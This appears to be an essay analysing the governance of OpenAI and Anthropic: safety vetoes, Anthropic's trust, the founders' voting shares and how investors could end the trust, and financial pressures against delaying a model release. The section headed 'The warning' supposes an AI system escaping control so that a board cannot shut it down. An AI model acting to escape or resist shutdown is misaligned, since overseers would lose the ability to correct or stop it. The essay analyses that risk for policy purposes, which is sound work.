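In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by the OpenAI Foundation. On paper, the foundation now has considerably more power than Anthropic's trust. It appoints and removes every director of the company. A memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general allows the foundation's Safety and Security Committee to halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Fried and Reiter add that the company's directors must ignore investors' interests on safety and security matters.

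The memorandum partly addresses an objection in Gatti's Jotwell review. Gatti argues that boards serve investors reasonably well without detailed instructions because pay, competition and the threat of takeover push managers in that direction, but that nothing comparable pushes them towards social goals. Unless those incentives can be changed, he thinks more specific contracts are the only workable approach. He worries that nobody negotiating them will represent the public, because corporate lawyers represent managers or investors. At OpenAI, an attorney general negotiated, and one result was a specific power to stop a release. Anthropic's trustees have no such power in the published descriptions of the trust.

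The restructuring did less to address the guardians' incentives. The foundation owns 26% of the company, so it has more to spend on charity when the company makes more money. Nearly all of its directors also sit on the company's board, where, as the nonprofit law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's original trustees, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer at the company. Altman or someone he designates still ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so when the safety committee steps in, it has to oppose a choice management has already made.

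Other scholars doubt that OpenAI's new structure serves its mission. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* argues that OpenAI is now mainly a business that earns income for a charity, whereas Anthropic still exists primarily to develop AI safely. Goldblatt, in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, argues that OpenAI's structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers". Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, but OpenAI already had a public purpose and used the form to make profit legitimate.

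Neither argument undermines the safety committee's formal veto, which is an improvement on 2023. By Tallarita's standards, OpenAI now has stronger legal constraints and an outside official monitoring it, while Anthropic has overseers with less reason to want profit. His central objection, that a veto over a release does not stop researchers from taking their knowledge to a competitor, applies to both companies. Neither has found a way to make an unpopular safety decision last.

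### The warning

Tallarita warned that even a company that had solved all these problems might lose control of its AI system. His warning relies on the economic theory of incomplete contracts. Because no contract can cover every eventuality, corporate governance gives someone the residual right of control, meaning the right to decide what happens to an asset in situations the contract doesn't cover. That right works only if the asset can still be controlled. With an AI system, the board might vote unanimously to shut the system down when it was already too late to do so.

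Better trustees or a better share structure would not help, because they only determine who has the right to decide. Tallarita therefore called for "extraordinary legal controls" like those governments use against nuclear proliferation and biological hazards.

A government could not switch off an uncontrollable system either, so the warning supports public regulation only if governments act before anyone builds one. The nuclear comparison suggests this reading, because nuclear controls restrict who can obtain dangerous materials in the first place. Governments can also bind more than one company. In the OpenAI crisis, Microsoft's job offers worked because OpenAI's staff could carry on elsewhere without the board's constraints. A law that also bound Microsoft would have removed that option, at least within one country. Gatti thinks a multilateral approach would ideally be the most effective,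 given AI's global impact.

Several people close to these experiments agree with Tallarita that responsibility for controlling catastrophic risk lies with governments. TIME reported that Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who voted to dismiss Altman, later wrote that self-regulation would be unenforceable under such immense profit incentives and that governments had to play an active role. Colson thought Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's but still inadequate for the most advanced AI. Tallarita wants corporate planners to keep experimenting, because good governance can help during the transition. But he does not think it can replace public control of catastrophic risk for long, and he urged governments to recognise their responsibility quickly.

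## Who can overrule the trust after the stock market listing

Fried and Reiter are reassured that Anthropic's investors can remove trustees who go too far. The stock market listing complicates that power because it gave the seven co-founders just over half of the votes on general shareholder matters.

### Ending the trust

The trust's original terms allowed three ways of amending it, according to Morley and colleagues. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the company's directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, which it now has. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust even if the trustees objected. The required supermajority was to grow over time, partly because Anthropic thought it would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

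Fried and Reiter explain that stockholders with a large enough majority can terminate the trust and remove the directors it appointed. They call this power a "kill switch", and Anthropic calls it a "failsafe". They noted that its full details were not public as of May 2026.

Without the failsafe, stockholders could do very little to overrule the trust. They can't vote out the trust's directors, and they couldn't easily rewrite the charter. Delaware normally requires the board to propose an amendment first, and the trust's appointees are a majority when every board seat is filled.

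In the S-1, Anthropic says the founders' 50.1% of the vote applies to "matters submitted to stockholders generally". Employees vote their Class E shares on what *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes as specified protections. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which suggests that employees have a vote on the trust's future.

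Outside investors' power to end the trust depends on whether the Class F share counts in the vote. If it does, they have at most 49.9% of the votes, short of even a simple majority, so the kill switch would protect them only when the founders agreed to use it. If it doesn't, investors could end the trust against the founders' wishes.

### A delayed release

Suppose Anthropic has finished a very profitable model and all seven board seats are filled. The four directors elected by the trust vote to delay its release by six months for safety testing. The other three vote to release it now, so the delay passes 4–3.

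The easiest way to overturn the delay is to persuade one trust-elected director to switch sides, which would make the vote 4–3 for release without any change to the trust. The trustees could replace that director, but the model might already be released by then. They couldn't order the delay themselves because, as Popular AI notes, Anthropic states in its S-1 that they have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

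If all four directors refuse to give in, their opponents could try to end the trust. The table gives the share of Class A votes they would need at three illustrative thresholds, which are not Anthropic's actual terms. The calculation assumes that every share is voted, that no separate employee vote is needed, and that the founders own no Class A shares.

| Supermajority required | Class F share counts, founders want release | Class F share counts, founders back the delay | Class F share does not count |
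| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-thirds | 33% of Class A votes | Impossible | 67% of Class A votes |
| 75% | 50% | Impossible | 75% |
| 85% | 70% | Impossible | 85% |

If the Class F share counts, it makes the trust either much easier to end or impossible to end, depending on what the founders want. With a two-thirds threshold, founders who wanted the model released would need only a third of the Class A votes, while founders who supported the delay could block everyone else.

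The founders might also disagree with each other. Popular AI reports that if a majority of the continuing founders can't agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. If three founders wanted the release, three wanted the delay and one couldn't decide, while Class A shareholders favoured ending the trust by 80% to 20%, the Class F votes would split 80–20 too, and so would the total. The founders' control would then pass to public investors because the founders were too divided over a safety decision to reach a majority.

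If Mowshowitz is right that the founders can overrule the trust with employees' help, and the founders can't do it alone, then employees who support the delay could preserve it by refusing to help, and those who want the release could help remove the directors blocking it.

Before any of these votes, a listed company has to send its shareholders formal documents, which usually takes weeks, so a short delay might be over before anyone could end the trust. The failsafe probably matters more as a threat, because directors who know that the founders and a modest share of investors could abolish their seats have a reason to avoid delays that those people would resent.

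### What founder control adds

According to Frazier, Tallarita's research on unequal voting rights informed the November interview, including the discussion of what would make a safety commitment last "even when in stark tension with profit". Founders of American companies who want to keep control usually take shares with ten votes each, while other shareholders get one vote per share.

Anthropic's design is far from this norm. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company. If he alone had held ten-vote shares, that stake would have given him about 17% of the vote. Founders with ten-vote shares must together keep about 9% of a company to hold a majority of the vote, but the Class F share has no such minimum.

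Lichtenberg compares Anthropic's share structure with those used by Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the New York Times. The Times is the closest precedent for the Class T share, because its controlling family elects about 70% of the directors through a separate class of stock. But the family's shares also entitle it to dividends, while Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company.

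The custom design was made with Anthropic's particular problem in mind, but there is little experience of how its parts would work in a dispute. Investors and courts have had decades to get used to ten-vote shares, whereas the Class F share and the trust it has to work alongside are both new.

Besides protecting against takeovers, founder control would stop an activist fund from winning any of the three seats outside the trust's control and stop shareholders from passing a resolution demanding faster releases. If the founders support a costly safety decision, public investors can complain or sell their shares, but they can't reverse it by voting.

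It offers no protection if the founders want to take the risk, and Tallarita wanted limits on executives as well as investors. The founders have small financial stakes. If a delay cost shareholders $10 billion, a founder with a 2% stake would lose about $200 million. Because that is a small part of the total, the founder may accept the loss more readily than investors as a group would, but it is still a strong personal reason to release the model.

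The trust's directors can check the founders, since a board majority can dismiss the chief executive. The Class F share lapses once most of the founders have left, so a board that dismissed enough of them might also end their voting control, depending on whether the share's terms treat dismissal as departure. In an open fight, the board could act faster than the founders because it can meet within a day, but its decision might be reversed, as happened at OpenAI.

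### Guardians who do too much

The Fried and Reiter paper's main evidence for keeping a kill switch is the case of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to a subsidiary board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. The directors could override Unilever to protect the company's "social mission" and "brand integrity", while Unilever kept control of operations and finance. For about two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

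In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Opponents organised boycotts, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever and the directors fought in court. During the dispute Unilever's chief executive resigned and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

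Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble", because the directors hurt investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They put OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman in the same category. In their view the cause is that such guardians answer to nobody and have no incentive to pursue the mission well. (Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes that the paper covers.)

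Fried and Reiter cite Tallarita's 2023 article as an example of the standard criticism that guardians will do too little because the company needs investors' money. They accept that this could happen and that a kill switch makes it more likely, since trustees whom stockholders can dismiss have less power to pursue their mission. They still think the switch is worth having, and expect any company that installs guardians in future to copy it.

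The Ben & Jerry's case is weaker support for this conclusion than it first appears, because it could equally support the conclusion that guardians need more power. The directors had enough power to start a dispute with Unilever but not enough to win it, because Unilever controlled operations and could supply the licensee another way. Anthropic's trustees are in a similar position, since they don't run the company either.

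Fried and Reiter also look at companies whose owners have a mission, and find few with the same conflict. Patagonia and Bosch have no outside investors to override. Hershey and Novo Nordisk have outside investors, but the missions of the bodies that control them fit well with making money. That leaves three relevant companies, including Anthropic, so there is very little evidence on how often guardians go too far.

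An unnecessary delay would also be a smaller mistake than releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic would lose revenue and perhaps its lead by delaying, whereas a dangerous model could kill people who never invested in the company. Anyone who takes that risk seriously should accept some unnecessary delays. Fried and Reiter's best reply is that a delay at one company may achieve little, since companies without guardians "will rush to seize profitable opportunities" that it gives up. Tallarita has a similar worry about competition but looks to governments for a solution, while Fried and Reiter think governments have limited ability to regulate such a fast-changing technology.

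Their paper came out before Anthropic filed its S-1. If the Class F share counts in a vote to end the trust, the safeguard they praise no longer works as they described. The founders would probably still end a trust that was about to destroy the company, because they would otherwise lose their own money and life's work. But investors would have no protection if the founders and the trustees agreed on an expensive policy.

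### Critics who think the trust is too weak

Other critics have the opposite concern, that the trust has too little power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch from before the listing, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust under rules that Anthropic had not published. It argued that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A later forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, described the company's governance as weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and said Anthropic had not clearly explained how it would decide to stop building more powerful models.

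The listing partly answers the complaint about investors, because the founders can now outvote them on general matters. It does less to answer the complaint about stopping. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, thinks the filing shows who can pause a release, but urges investors to test whether that authority "survives a missed revenue target". Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Berkeley Law professor* (2026) that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery".

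In its S-1, Anthropic warns investors that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. The warning is some evidence that the structure is less powerless than its critics fear. That evidence is limited, because companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, and the difficulty comes from the founders' votes as well as the trust.

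Anthropic also says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to the Reuters report that KSL carried, directors would have to follow the company's public benefit provisions even if the Class T stock passed to someone not committed to the mission. This is some reassurance, but the provisions leave directors a great deal of freedom. A board chosen by a less committed owner could follow them and still release the model that the trust's directors had delayed.

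### Pressures that votes do not remove

Even if nobody could end the trust, its directors would have to consider how Anthropic would pay for a delay. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Before the listing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) says the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale after costs. That would give it about $248 billion, less than a third of the commitments. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new investors.

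Anthropic's business is growing fast enough that this may be manageable. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Mowshowitz also reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, which is better than press predictions that the company will burn billions. But growth at this rate makes waiting expensive. If a delay kept revenue flat for a quarter instead of growing another 45%, Anthropic would lose about $7.6 billion in sales.

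The company's strategy makes a delay even harder. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic plans to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Directors who voted for a long delay would therefore overrule the company's stated strategy as well as postpone a product.

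Some of Anthropic's suppliers have become its shareholders and potential lenders. Google bought about $10 billion of stock, which reduced the further financing Anthropic could request from it, subject to conditions, from $20 billion to $10 billion. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers to help finance the rent, bought about $1 billion of stock. A supplier, like Microsoft at OpenAI, can have influence without a vote because it can offer less credit or capacity when the company most needs them. Nothing suggests that Google or Broadcom has threatened to do this over safety.

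Employees also have reasons to care about the share price. The stock closed at $88.91 on its second day of trading, so an employee with 10,000 shares had about $889,000 in stock and would lose roughly $178,000 if a delay cut the price by a fifth. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, distinguishes "IPO hopefuls" from the company's true believers and effective altruists, who belong to a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources. If the founders did ask employees to help overrule the trust, the vote would affect many employees' savings as well as the safety of the model.
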